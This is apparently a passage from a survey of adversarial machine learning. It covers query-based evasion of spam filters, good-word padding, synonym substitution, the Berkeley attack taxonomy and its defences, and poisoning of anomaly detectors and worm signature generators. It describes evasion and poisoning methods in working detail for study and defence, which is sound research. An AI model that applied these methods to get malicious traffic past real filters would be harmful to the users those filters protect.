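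Barreno and colleagues objected that the new filter can be wrong when the attacker changes nothing. In the small example, the adversary-aware filter is built on the assumption that a spammer would add three words to "free watch". If the message arrives without them, no spam original leads to it, so its probability under spam is zero and the filter passes it. The original filter would have blocked it. The same assumption explains the drop in false positives. According to Dalvi and colleagues, the filter can pass suspicious but unaltered messages because spammers are not expected to send them. A spammer who leaves messages unaltered may therefore do better than one who disguises them, but the Ling-Spam results don't include a test of the new filter on unaltered spam.

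In a simulation of repeated play between a spammer and a filter, the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the filter's answers in each round and used it to choose which words to add to his messages. These words became common in spam, so they no longer looked innocent in the next model and he stopped using them. They then became rare in spam and looked innocent again, so he went back to them in the round after that. The filter's average utility kept alternating between two values, although the adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

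Game theory looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player wants to change alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists when every possible alteration has a cost of either one unit or infinity, but finding it requires knowing the exact probability of every message. In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) modeled a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender then adjusts the classifier. In their example, a detector looks for computers sending spam by counting their outgoing messages. The attacker sends fewer messages to stay below the threshold, and the defender lowers the threshold until lowering it further would flag too many legitimate computers. At that point, neither gains by changing strategy. If too much spam remains, the defender needs another feature, but one that works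 well at the start may be of little use at the equilibrium.

### Evasion by asking questions

In *Adversarial Classification*, the spammer knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic and assumed that he has only one message the filter blocks, one it passes, and the ability to send test messages. From each test, or query, he learns whether the filter blocked the message. If the filter belongs to a public mail service, he can send the tests to his own account.

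Write c(x) = 1 if the filter blocks message x and c(x) = 0 if it passes it, and let a(x) be the cost to the spammer of sending x in place of the message he would ideally send. The minimal adversarial cost is

MAC(c, a) = the smallest a(x) among all messages x with c(x) = 0

The adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) problem is to find a message with this cost. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable, for a given family of cost functions, if some algorithm always solves the problem using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. It is ACRE k-learnable if the algorithm need only find a message that costs at most k times the minimum.

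A PAC learner has to be right about most inputs from some distribution, but a spammer needs only one message that gets through the filter and still sells his product. He doesn't need to know the filter's rule, and he may find such a message while knowing very little about how the filter treats anything else.

Some classifiers are hard to attack with queries. If a filter passes only two messages and the spammer already has the one that suits him less, he can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message. Simple rules, however, can be worked out quickly. If a filter blocks a message only when it meets every condition on a list, the spammer can start from a blocked message and reverse one feature at a time. Each reversal that gets the message through reveals a condition, so he has the whole list after one query per feature.

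### Linear filters with continuous features

Most spam filters of the time were linear. Lowd and Meek begin with linear classifiers whose features, such as message length, can take any value.

The attacker starts from the blocked message and changes its features one by one to match the passed message. When the filter's decision flips, the feature he has just changed must have a nonzero weight. He uses this weight as his unit of measurement. He then repeatedly halves the range in which the decision flips, until he finds a value of this feature that puts the message almost exactly on the decision boundary. Finally, he moves the message one unit away from the boundary.

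From there, the attacker tests every other feature with a line search. He increases the change to the feature until the classifier's answer flips, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the flip. If a feature has to change by 4 to have the same effect as a change of 1 in the reference feature, its weight is a quarter as large. Each halving doubles the precision, so even an accurate estimate takes few queries. Researchers later used related methods to steal whole models through their prediction interfaces.

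Once the spammer has the weights, he needs to change only one feature. If costs are proportional to the size of the change, he should pick the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost, because changing it shifts the classifier's score the most for a given cost. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets him as close to the minimal cost as he likes.

### Linear filters with words as features

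Line search doesn't work on words, which are either in a message or not. It can be very hard even to tell whether a word matters at all, because a word with a tiny weight affects the answer only in a message whose other words have weights that add up to almost exactly the threshold. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as the subset sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. A fast method would also solve a large class of other problems for which no fast method is known.

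The spammer can get around this, because he doesn't need to know about every word. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from the legitimate message, which certainly gets through, and counts the changes that separate it from the ideal spam. It undoes these changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still gets through the filter. When it can't undo any single change, it tries to replace two changes with a different one, and it stops when this fails too.

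On the small filter, the spammer's ideal message is again "free watch", and he knows that "thanks meeting agenda" gets through. The two messages differ by five words. He puts "free" back, and the message passes with a score of −1.6. He puts "watch" back, and it still passes, at −0.1. Taking out any of the three innocent words now gets the message blocked. He then tries removing two of them along with either "free" or "watch", but all six attempts are blocked, the best with a score of 0.1. After eleven queries, he has a message that passes with three changes from the ideal one, and he hasn't learned any of the filter's weights.

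If all changes count equally, the algorithm's message never has more than twice as many changes as the minimum needed to pass the filter. Suppose another message got through with fewer than half as many changes. Those changes would have to achieve the same result, so the best of them would achieve more than the two least useful changes in the spammer's message combined. The algorithm would already have replaced those two with that one. In the example, the minimum is two changes, deleting "free" and "watch", which leaves an empty message that scores 0 but can't advertise watches. Lowd and Meek mention that removing the product's name should count for more than removing other words, but the guarantee holds only when all changes count equally.

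They tested the algorithm on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled themselves. One filter used naive Bayes. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, but chooses the weights jointly to separate the two classes and doesn't assume that words are independent. Each had almost 290,000 features. The attacker could use only ordinary English words, either 23,000 from a spelling dictionary or the 1,000 most common in the training mail. These are the medians from 1,000 runs for each combination:

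| Filter | Word list | Changed words | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 |

The disguise was never more than 1.5 times the minimum length, and over half the time it was within 17% of the minimum. The shorter word list made the disguise somewhat longer but cut the number of queries by about 90%.

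These figures leave out the runs in which the attack could not start. In 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, swapping words between the bodies of the two starting messages never changed the filter's classification, because other features, such as those from the header, determined it. Lowd and Meek thought that a spammer could fix this by adjusting the subject line or starting from another pair of messages. The worst cases also took far more queries than the median, with one attack on naive Bayes taking nearly 6.5 million.

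### Good-word attacks

Even 10,000 queries is a lot for one message. A spammer who sends many messages would do better to find a list of words once and add it to every message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek used the same Hotmail data to measure how many added words it would take to get half of the currently blocked spam through the filter.

A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made spam look worse to both filters, which agrees with Graham-Cumming's 2004 result. Most email was spam by then, and much of it already contained random words, so a random word was on average a sign of spam. The most common English words helped, but the spammer typically needed over 1,000 of them. The best guesses were words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam, which a spammer could find by comparing a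 public collection of news articles or forum posts with a public archive of spam. With the right collection, 112 such words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. But the spammer would have had to pick the right collection for the filter. Reuters articles worked best against naive Bayes but worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer needed 735 words.

This weakens Graham's argument that the spammer can't know a recipient's innocent words. The Hotmail filters were trained on mail from many users, so their innocent words were those of the general population. The argument may still hold for a filter trained on one person's mail.

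Querying the filter makes the lists much shorter. The simpler of two active attacks starts like the ACRE attack, by finding a message that the filter only just blocks. The spammer then adds one dictionary word at a time to this message, and any word that gets it through is a good one. The other attack looks for the best words. It adds a spammy word to the message, so that only good words strong enough to outweigh it can get the message through. Repeating this with different spammy words shows which good words are strongest.

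| Attack | Words (queries), naive Bayes | Words (queries), maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses, no queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether the longer search is worthwhile depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for a list that gets 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

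The more accurate filter was easier to attack. Maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false positives, but it gave some words very large weights, and a spammer who found those words needed only nine. Limiting the weights forced the spammer to use 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. Both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate messages, partly because volunteers had mislabelled some of them, and they became more vulnerable when Lowd and Meek lowered that rate to 5%.

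They considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can search the web for real paragraphs that contain the words he wants. The filter could also give random wrong answers, but the spammer can repeat each query and take the majority. Graham-Cumming thought that denying spammers any feedback defeated active attacks trivially. That is plausible for a private filter once the mail program stops loading remote images and the server stops returning error messages. But denying feedback does little to protect a service like Hotmail, where the spammer can check his own inbox.

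Retraining was the only defense that worked against padding spam with good words. Padding from a list of 1,000 good words cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63%, or by 87% if the list contained the strongest words. It cut the amount that maximum entropy blocked by over 99% with either list. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on 5,000 additional messages in which the spam carried such padding, and gave these messages extra weight. The filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack. Because the test spam and the retraining spam came from the same attack, the result shows only that a filter can learn to discount a list it has seen. The spammer can find another list, as he did in the repeated game, and Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that filters would learn faster than he could search.

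### Synonyms, and filters that look beyond words

Padding can also give spam away, because some filters learned to detect blocks of unrelated words. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues therefore tried replacing words instead, as in the synonym test of 2004. Their program looked up each suspicious word in a lexical database, used the context to work out its meaning, and substituted a synonym with a lower spam score. The strongest version also disguised the worst remaining words by replacing a letter with a similar-looking character.

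The spammer needs to know which words are suspicious. He can learn this from his own filter if other people's filters were trained on similar spam, and Karlberger and colleagues found that they probably were. In three archives of spam from 2006, about 80% of the 100 most common words in one month were also among the 100 most common in another. This evidence concerns spam from 2006 and 2007 and does not show how common padding or word substitution is in spam from 2025 and 2026.

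They tested the strongest version on 100 spam messages from May 2007. The number that got through rose from 25 to 56 for DSPAM, a filter that relied mainly on Bayesian scores, but only from 25 to 32 for SpamAssassin and from 15 to 23 for Gmail. These gains were much smaller than on Ling-Spam, where synonym substitution got 408 of 481 messages past naive Bayes. The substitution lowered SpamAssassin's Bayesian scores considerably, but this filter also checked the links in a message against lists of known spam sites. SpamAssassin blocked any message that reached 5 points, and a single listed link could add more than 10, while the most innocent wording subtracted only 2.6.

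## The Berkeley taxonomies, 2006–2011

By 2005, researchers had analysed corrupted training data, disguised break-ins and padded spam, but largely as separate problems. In 2006, Barreno, Nelson, Sears, Joseph and Tygar at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a single classification for all of them. They and their colleagues revised it over the next five years, moving some attacks from one class to another.

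### Three axes and eight classes

Barreno and colleagues described each attack by its influence on training, its specificity and the security violation it causes:

- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack concerns any of a wide class. This is a continuous scale.
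- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, while an availability attack makes the system unusable.

Later researchers mostly call causative attacks "poisoning", though *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) reserves the word for those in which the attacker injects specially crafted points into the training data. Evasion is the main kind of exploratory attack. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), Barreno considered causative attacks more fundamentally attacks on learning than exploratory ones. An attacker can cause many kinds of system to make mistakes by altering their inputs, but can teach a false rule only to a system that learns.

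Two choices on each of three axes give eight classes. The group first illustrated them with an intrusion detector. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues used a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular spam | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any one of several spams | Train the filter to block legitimate mail in general |
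| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one particular spam | Flood one particular inbox with replies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam will get through | Flood any of several inboxes with replies |

In a causative integrity attack, the spammer trains the filter to accept a message he plans to send later. He first sends harmless mail with the same words, such as the rearranged watch advertisement in the first section, so that the filter learns to associate these words with legitimate mail. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the real campaign begins, and it may fail for words that strongly suggest spam, such as "Viagra". In a causative availability attack, he sends spam full of ordinary words, as in the earlier example with "meeting", so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail.

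The padded and reworded spam described in the previous section is an exploratory integrity attack. As an example of an exploratory availability attack, Barreno and colleagues imagined a spammer who puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large spam campaign. The victim then receives the bounced messages, out-of-office replies and angry complaints, and can hardly find his real mail among them.

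Specificity affects integrity and availability attacks differently. An indiscriminate integrity attack is easier than a targeted one, because the spammer has many variants of his message and needs only one to get through. An indiscriminate availability attack has to cause more errors than a targeted one, because the user must lose confidence in the whole filter. The target is usually a message, but when a flood of replies affects an entire inbox, the target is a person.

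The axis also separated very little of the existing research. When Barreno and colleagues sorted the literature into a table in 2010, they listed every paper on causative attacks as both targeted and indiscriminate. Only three papers, all on evasion, appeared under just one heading.

### How the definitions changed

In 2006, the Berkeley group defined an exploratory attack as a way of discovering information about the learner, by probing it or analysing it offline. By 2010, the group defined it as an attack that exploits the classifier's mistakes without affecting training, which suits the name "exploratory" less well. A spammer who adds common English words to his message and never finds out whether it arrived fits the 2006 definition poorly, because he has discovered nothing, but if the message gets through, he has exploited a mistake. Someone who works out a filter's weights and does nothing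 with them has carried out an exploratory attack only in the 2006 sense. In the 2010 version, probing is one of several ways to get the knowledge needed for an attack.

The meaning of availability changed too. In 2006, an availability attack meant causing so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system became effectively unusable. In 2010, it meant causing denial of service, usually through false positives. If an attacker trains a filter to pass nearly all spam and its owner switches it off, that is an availability attack by the 2006 definition but an integrity attack by the 2010 one.

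The change also extended the category to much smaller attacks. If a business gets a customer's filter to block a single bid from a competitor, it has caused one false positive, and the filter remains usable. This is a targeted availability attack in the 2010 table. In the 2006 table, an attack belonged in the same cell only if it caused enough errors to make the system unusable for one person or service.

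In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) left these differences unresolved. They listed the 2006 definitions almost word for word, then explained them in the 2010 wording. They also added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner.

### The exploratory and causative games

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues also expressed the taxonomy as two games between a defender and an attacker. The exploratory game goes as follows:

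1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, such as naive Bayes with particular settings.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing test inputs.
3. A training set X arrives from a fixed distribution P_T, and the defender's procedure turns it into a classifier, f = H(X).
4. The attacker's procedure uses what he knows of X and f to produce a test distribution, P_E = A_E(X, f).
5. A test set E arrives from P_E, and the players add up the cost of the classifier's answers:

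total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over every (x, y) in E

Here C(x, f(x), y) is the cost to the defender when the classifier gives the label f(x) to an input x whose true label is y.

Both players choose their procedures before any data exist, but the attacker's procedure runs only after training, so it can take the finished classifier into account. Depending on the setting, the attacker may know all of X and f, or only the answers to a few queries.

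For the small filter from the first section, the defender might choose naive Bayes, and the attacker might choose the procedure of adding the most innocent words until the message passes. Training then produces the five weights, and the attacker's procedure turns "free watch" into "free watch thanks meeting agenda".

In the causative game, the attacker chooses a second procedure, A_T, along with A_E in step 2. A_T determines the training distribution P_T, so the attacker acts both before and after training. In the earlier attack on "meeting", for example, he uses A_T to send the filter's owner the extra spam, and the filter then blocks a legitimate message in which "meeting" is the only word it recognizes. He doesn't have to alter any test inputs.

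The influence axis therefore determines which moves the attacker has. The defender goes first in both games and must commit to a learning procedure that the attacker can study. Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, had given the filter the last move. Because both sides keep moving in practice, the Berkeley group included a repeated version of the game, in which the players know everything that happened in earlier rounds.

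The other two axes determine the shape of the cost function. In a simple version,

C(x, f(x), y) = v(x) if the classifier makes the kind of error the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise

where v(x) is the importance of the input x. In an integrity attack, the costly error is a false negative, and in an availability attack it is a false positive. In a targeted attack, v(x) is large for a few inputs and zero for the rest, while in an indiscriminate attack it is spread over many. In his thesis, Barreno generally assumed a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. By 2010, the group assumed only a similar gain, and added that their arguments didn't depend on it.

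The games specify who moves when, but not how much damage a particular attacker can do. The group had calculated that damage in 2006 for one very simple detector. *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* (Laskov and Kloft, 2009) proposed a general method. The analyst formally specifies the learner and the attacker's constraints, computes the best possible attack and derives an upper limit on its effect.

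### What the attacker knows and controls

The group's assumption that the attacker knows the learning algorithm follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from an 1883 work on military cryptography. The principle holds that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, since a system that relies on a secret is compromised as soon as the secret gets out. Huang and colleagues also warned that an analysis may be too pessimistic if it always assumes an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data, and can therefore reconstruct the classifier exactly.

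The Berkeley researchers considered separately what an attacker might know about the algorithm, the features and the data. The algorithm is the hardest to hide, and the source code of SpamBayes was freely available. A designer may hope to keep the features secret, but many are standard, such as single words in a text, and an attacker may be able to approximate unusual features with simpler ones. It is more reasonable to assume that much of the data is secret, because other parts of a system often protect its users' data. Even so, the attacker may know which language the victim writes in and how often people use particular words, and he knows what he has sent.

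Huang and colleagues also distinguished two models of what the attacker can change. In the insertion model, he contributes a limited number of examples but can make them anything he likes. This model suits spam, and its attacker resembles the adversary in Valiant's theory. In the alteration model, he can change every example, but only by a limited amount. This suits a monitor that records the volume of network traffic in each time interval. The attacker can't insert an extra interval or remove other people's traffic, but he can add some traffic to any interval.

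An attacker may not control how messages are labeled. People who filter their own mail have no reason to mislabel it on purpose, so the attacker has to trick them into it. Huang and colleagues thought it difficult to get people to mark spam as legitimate, but more realistic to get them to mark a garbled message as spam. They therefore concentrated on availability attacks against SpamBayes, which work even when the recipient correctly labels every attack message as spam. A public webmail service is more exposed, because some of its users may be spammers who deliberately mislabel messages.

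### Proposed defences

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues matched defences to the classes of attack:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Regularisation, randomisation | Regularisation, randomisation |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Regularisation | Regularisation |
| Exploratory, targeted | Information hiding, randomisation | Information hiding |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Information hiding | No separate entry |

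They described these proposals as speculative and left the question of how well they work to future research.

Regularisation is the technical name for the penalty on complicated rules from the first section:

f* = the f in F that minimises Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ·J(f)

J(f) might be the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty prevents overfitting and reduces the influence of the training data, including the attacker's, on the rule. It can also express prior knowledge. Suppose the defender trusts the original counts for "meeting", 30 in 1,000 spam messages and 100 in 1,000 legitimate ones, and adds them to the current counts as if they were further mail. After the attack, the word occurs in 160 of 2,100 spam messages and 200 of 2,000 legitimate ones. Its weight is then about −0.3 instead of +0.2, so the filter still treats the word as evidence that a message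 is legitimate. But the filter will also adapt more slowly if "meeting" does become common in spam.

Randomisation moves the decision boundary by small random amounts. Barreno and colleagues suggested it for targeted attacks, because a small shift is more likely to matter to an attacker who needs one particular input misclassified. In his thesis, Barreno added that a randomised intrusion detector would occasionally raise an alarm even at an intrusion that the attacker has learned to hide. If it does so 5% of the time, an intruder has about an 8% chance of going unnoticed 50 times in a row. This is of little use against spam, since a spammer can easily tolerate losing 5% of his messages. By 2010, the group thought that randomisation was probably appropriate in only a few situations. It makes the attacker work harder for information without reducing what is available in principle, and it may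 cause the classifier to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Information hiding means keeping the attacker from learning about the training data, the features or the boundary. In 2008, Barreno suggested that secret features might hinder an attacker. In 2010, the group instead advised designers to choose features that are essential to the harmful activity. Otherwise, a detector may learn accidental patterns in its training data, which an attacker can easily imitate or remove. This could happen with a well-known test collection for intrusion detection, in which irrelevant details distinguished attacks from normal traffic.

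Huang and colleagues reported a result that weakens the case for secrecy. It applies to classifiers, including linear filters, for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If a disguise is measured by the sum of the changes to each feature, an attacker can use a polynomial number of queries to find one close to the smallest that gets past the classifier, without mapping the whole boundary. A real attacker has a harder task in that each query has to be an actual email, not just a point in feature space, and he may not be able to send so many. But he can stop as soon as he finds a disguise that is small enough for his purposes.

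The defender can also give the attacker false information. Barreno and colleagues suggested making the attacker believe that a detector doesn't recognise a certain intrusion. If that intrusion then becomes more frequent, the defender knows that he has an opponent. This reverses the roles, since the attacker is now learning from data that the defender has corrupted. In 2010, the group still thought that false feedback might work in some settings, but pointed out that a defender can't close every channel through which an attacker gets real feedback.

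They also considered an attacker who may control all the training data and can change his strategy in every round. The defender runs several classifiers, called experts, with different security properties. He combines their predictions, giving more weight to experts that have performed well so far. His regret is the difference between his losses and those of the best single expert. For example, if the best of ten filters makes 200 errors on 10,000 messages and the combination makes 250, the regret is 50 errors, or 0.5% of the messages. In certain versions of this game, some weighting methods guarantee that the average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds increases. The combination then does about as well as the best expert, but this does not help against an attack that defeats all of them.

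In 2010, Barreno and colleagues still called their work on defences "more tentative" than the rest, although they had tested a method of rejecting harmful training messages on SpamBayes. They expected that making an algorithm more robust in the worst case would generally make it less effective on average. A year later, Huang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence against evasion.

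### Attacks that the taxonomy handles badly

The two exploratory availability cells remained nearly empty. The only research Barreno and colleagues listed there in 2010 was a study of denial-of-service attacks on the internet, which do not involve learning. They suspected that anyone who wants to disrupt a system but can't influence its training has easier ways to do so. The attacker's limited control over inputs also helps to explain the gap. An attacker can evade a filter by changing his own message, but to cause a false positive in the same way he would have to change someone else's. Huang and colleagues noted that outsiders can usually create only harmful inputs.

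The group's examples avoid this problem, but in most of them the classifier makes no mistake. In Barreno's thesis, the attacker sends intrusions that appear to come from an innocent computer, and the detector blocks that computer. The detector correctly recognises the intrusions, and the harm comes from its policy of blocking their apparent source. In the flood of replies, the filter may also be right, since bounced messages and complaints are not spam. The group also suggested sending many emails with pictures to a filter that searches pictures for advertisements. This search takes much longer than reading text, so it can delay other mail even if the filter classifies every message correctly.

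The games can't fully represent such attacks. Their cost function depends only on the input, its true label and the label the classifier gives it, so it doesn't account for delay or for what the attacker learns.

The taxonomy also assumes that there are only two classes. SpamBayes has three labels: spam, legitimate and unsure. Barreno and colleagues distinguished only between messages that the user sees and messages that he doesn't, and left systems with more classes to future work. Barreno acknowledged in his thesis that too many "unsure" messages are almost as troublesome as ordinary errors. With more classes, some errors are neither false positives nor false negatives. If a program sorts legitimate mail into work, private and newsletters, an attacker who gets an invoice filed under newsletters has caused such an error.

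Privacy violations are harmful even if the classifier labels every input correctly. The Berkeley group wrote in 2006 that knowledge of the decision boundary might reveal confidential information about the training set, and in 2010 that a filter's treatment of certain keywords might reveal something about its owner's mail. But the taxonomy had no class for such attacks until Huang and colleagues added one.

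They analysed it separately, using Cynthia Dwork's definition of differential privacy. Let M be a procedure that answers a question about a dataset and adds random noise to the answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in a single entry, and for any answer t,

ln [P(M(D₁) = t) / P(M(D₂) = t)] ≤ ε

(This ε is unrelated to the target error in PAC learning.) If ε is 0.1, no answer is more than about 1.1 times as likely with one dataset as with the other. Suppose the question is how many training messages contain the word "merger". Changing one message alters the count by at most 1, and noise with an average size of 10 is enough for this level of privacy. The attacker then can't tell from one answer whether the true count is 41 or 42.

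The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every message except one. He could simulate the answers for each possible version of the missing message and see which simulation best matches the real answers. But if ε is small enough, the simulations differ so little that he would need a very large number of queries to tell them apart. The guarantee also holds if he planted the other messages himself, so it covers both exploratory and causative attacks.

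Adding more noise increases privacy but makes the answers less useful, and researchers had proved that a system can't be both highly private and highly useful. Huang and colleagues suspected that randomness would also help against integrity and availability attacks, but they knew of few positive results.

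## Poisoning worm detectors, traffic monitors and spam filters, 2006–2010

The 2006 paper that introduced the Berkeley taxonomy also calculated how much effort one poisoning attack would take against a detector simple enough to analyse exactly. Over the next four years, researchers attacked more realistic learning systems: generators of worm signatures, the spam filter SpamBayes and a monitor of network traffic.

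### Dragging a detector's centre

Barreno and colleagues considered a detector that represents each network event as a point and accepts it as normal if it lies within a fixed distance R of a centre, the mean of the training data. The accepted region is a hypersphere, or a circle if there are only two features. The detector keeps retraining but adds only points it has accepted to its training data, so an attacker can't shift the centre with one point from far away.

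The attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion that lies outside the sphere. His best strategy is to send points at the boundary, on the straight line from the centre to the intrusion. The detector accepts them, and its mean and boundary move towards the intrusion, so he can place his next points further out.

Suppose the detector starts with N honest points. In round i the attacker adds αᵢ points, which brings his total to Mᵢ. Each new point lies at distance R from the current mean, so the round moves the mean by R·αᵢ/(N + Mᵢ). The total displacement, measured in radii, is

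D = Σᵢ αᵢ / (N + Mᵢ)

The attacker's old points stay in the denominator, so they weigh the sphere down and make it harder to move later. If he sends all M points in one round, the displacement is M/(N + M), which is less than one radius however many he sends. He does best with one point per round. The sum is then 1/(N+1) + 1/(N+2) + … + 1/(N+M), which is at most ln(1 + M/N). Solving for M gives the minimum number of attack points:

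M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

If there are 1,000 honest points, the attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the sphere by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. Moving it in fewer rounds takes more points. In a version of the model with no honest data, moving the sphere three radii takes 27 points in four rounds, while the lower bound for ten rounds is 10.

The bound holds even though the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data. But it assumes that the detector never discards data. If the detector dropped one of its original honest points each time it accepted a new one, about 690 attack points, rather than 1,700, would move it by one radius.

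In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed attackers under tighter limits, including one who controls only part of the traffic. They found that poisoning works well against an unconstrained detector, but that suitable constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult. Each attack point pulls the sphere's centre forward in proportion to the radius, while an average honest point pulls it back in proportion to how far it has moved. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the accepted points, the two pulls balance at a displacement of ν/(1 − ν) radii. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can therefore move the centre no more than 0.11 radii, however long the attack continues, and would need 75% to move it three radii.

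This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest traffic. Once the sphere has moved far enough, some honest points fall outside it and false alarms increase. Kloft and Laskov therefore also derived a bound for the case where the defender limits the false positive rate.

### Red herrings for worm detectors

A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another through a flaw in their software. Analysts could not write a signature, a pattern of bytes for firewalls to block, before a fast worm had spread, so researchers built programs to generate signatures automatically. One of these, Polygraph, was designed for polymorphic worms, which disguise most of their bytes differently in each copy. Every copy must still contain the few fixed byte strings that trigger the flaw. Polygraph looked for these strings, called tokens, by comparing a pool of suspicious traffic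 with a pool of innocuous traffic.

Newsome, Karp and Song, who designed Polygraph, showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that a worm's author can defeat it by controlling only what the worm looks like. The attack works even when every sample in both pools is correctly labeled.

The simplest of Polygraph's methods, the conjunction learner, lists every token that occurs in all the suspicious samples. Its signature blocks any traffic that contains the whole list. In a red herring attack, the worm carries extra tokens that it doesn't need. The extra tokens end up in the signature, and later copies of the worm evade it by leaving them out.

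The worm can do this at random. Suppose there are α useless tokens, and each copy of the worm includes each of them with probability p. After the learner has collected s samples, about α·p^s of the tokens have occurred in every one, so they are in the signature. A new copy is blocked only if it contains them all, so the signature misses a share

1 − p^(α·p^s)

of new copies. With 400 tokens, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, the signature contains about 242 useless tokens and misses 70% of the worm's copies. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula with a real exploit against a web server, in which they used 800 bytes of padding to hold the tokens.

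A worm can also include all 400 tokens at first and drop one each time a new signature appears. Each signature then misses all new copies until the learner catches a sample without the dropped token. This is more effective, but the worm has to detect when the signature has changed.

Newsome and colleagues simulated the spread of a worm among a million vulnerable computers. The learner watched 1,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, and the worm tried addresses at random. For each attempt that the learner saw, the worm made about 4.3 million others, which reached about 1,000 vulnerable computers. The learner needed five samples to detect an ordinary polymorphic worm, which had infected 4,990 computers by then. When the worm dropped tokens, the learner needed 400 samples, and the worm infected 330,000 computers. The simulation favoured the defender because it assumed that every new signature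 reached all computers instantly.

A rival system, Hamsa, was less vulnerable because it stopped adding tokens once its signature caused few enough false positives. Under the random attack with the settings above, Hamsa missed 5% of copies, while Polygraph missed 70%.

### When legitimate traffic looks more like the worm than the worm does

Polygraph could also generate Bayes signatures, which add up a weight for each token as the small spam filter does for words. Red herrings didn't work against these signatures, because Polygraph chose the threshold by measuring false positives on innocuous traffic, and the extra tokens only raised the worm's own score.

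Newsome and colleagues therefore devised the correlated outlier attack. The worm's author picks tokens that usually occur together in a small share of legitimate requests, and puts only some of them in each copy of the worm. For example, suppose ten such tokens occur together in 5% of legitimate requests, and each copy contains three of them, chosen at random. Each token then occurs in 30% of the worm's copies and has a weight of ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.8. If the strings that the worm needs occur in one legitimate request in 10,000, they have a weight of 9.2.

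| Traffic | Score from the ten tokens | Score from the worm's own strings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the worm | 5.4 | 9.2 | 14.6 |
| A legitimate request with all ten tokens | 17.9 | 0 | 17.9 |

Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks 5% of legitimate traffic, so the attacker gains whether the defender lets the worm through or turns away real users. Collecting more samples doesn't help, because the scores are already accurate estimates.

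The attacker can't see the innocuous traffic, so he must guess which tokens occur in it at the right frequency, unless he plants them in advance. Polygraph's designers had proposed using recordings of innocuous traffic made before anyone knew of the flaw, so that they couldn't contain the worm. But a patient attacker can send harmless requests containing his chosen tokens long before he finds a flaw to exploit.

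Newsome and colleagues thought the same attack would work on spam filters. If spam used the vocabulary of job offers, the recipient would have to let it through or risk losing a real offer.

### Decoys and allergies

An attacker has more options if he can get harmless traffic into the suspicious pool. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues sent a decoy with each copy of a worm. The decoy looked similar but lacked the strings needed for the exploit. Systems that label traffic by its source or destination, such as those that treat everything sent to an unused computer as suspicious, would put both in that pool.

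Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a suspicious pool that was 80% noise, because it grouped similar samples before looking for common tokens. Perdisci and colleagues gave each decoy some random strings in common with the worm copy it accompanied. These strings were longer than the ones the exploit needed, so a signature made from them looked more specific. Polygraph would therefore group each copy with its own decoy and produce a signature from the random strings, which no later copy contained.

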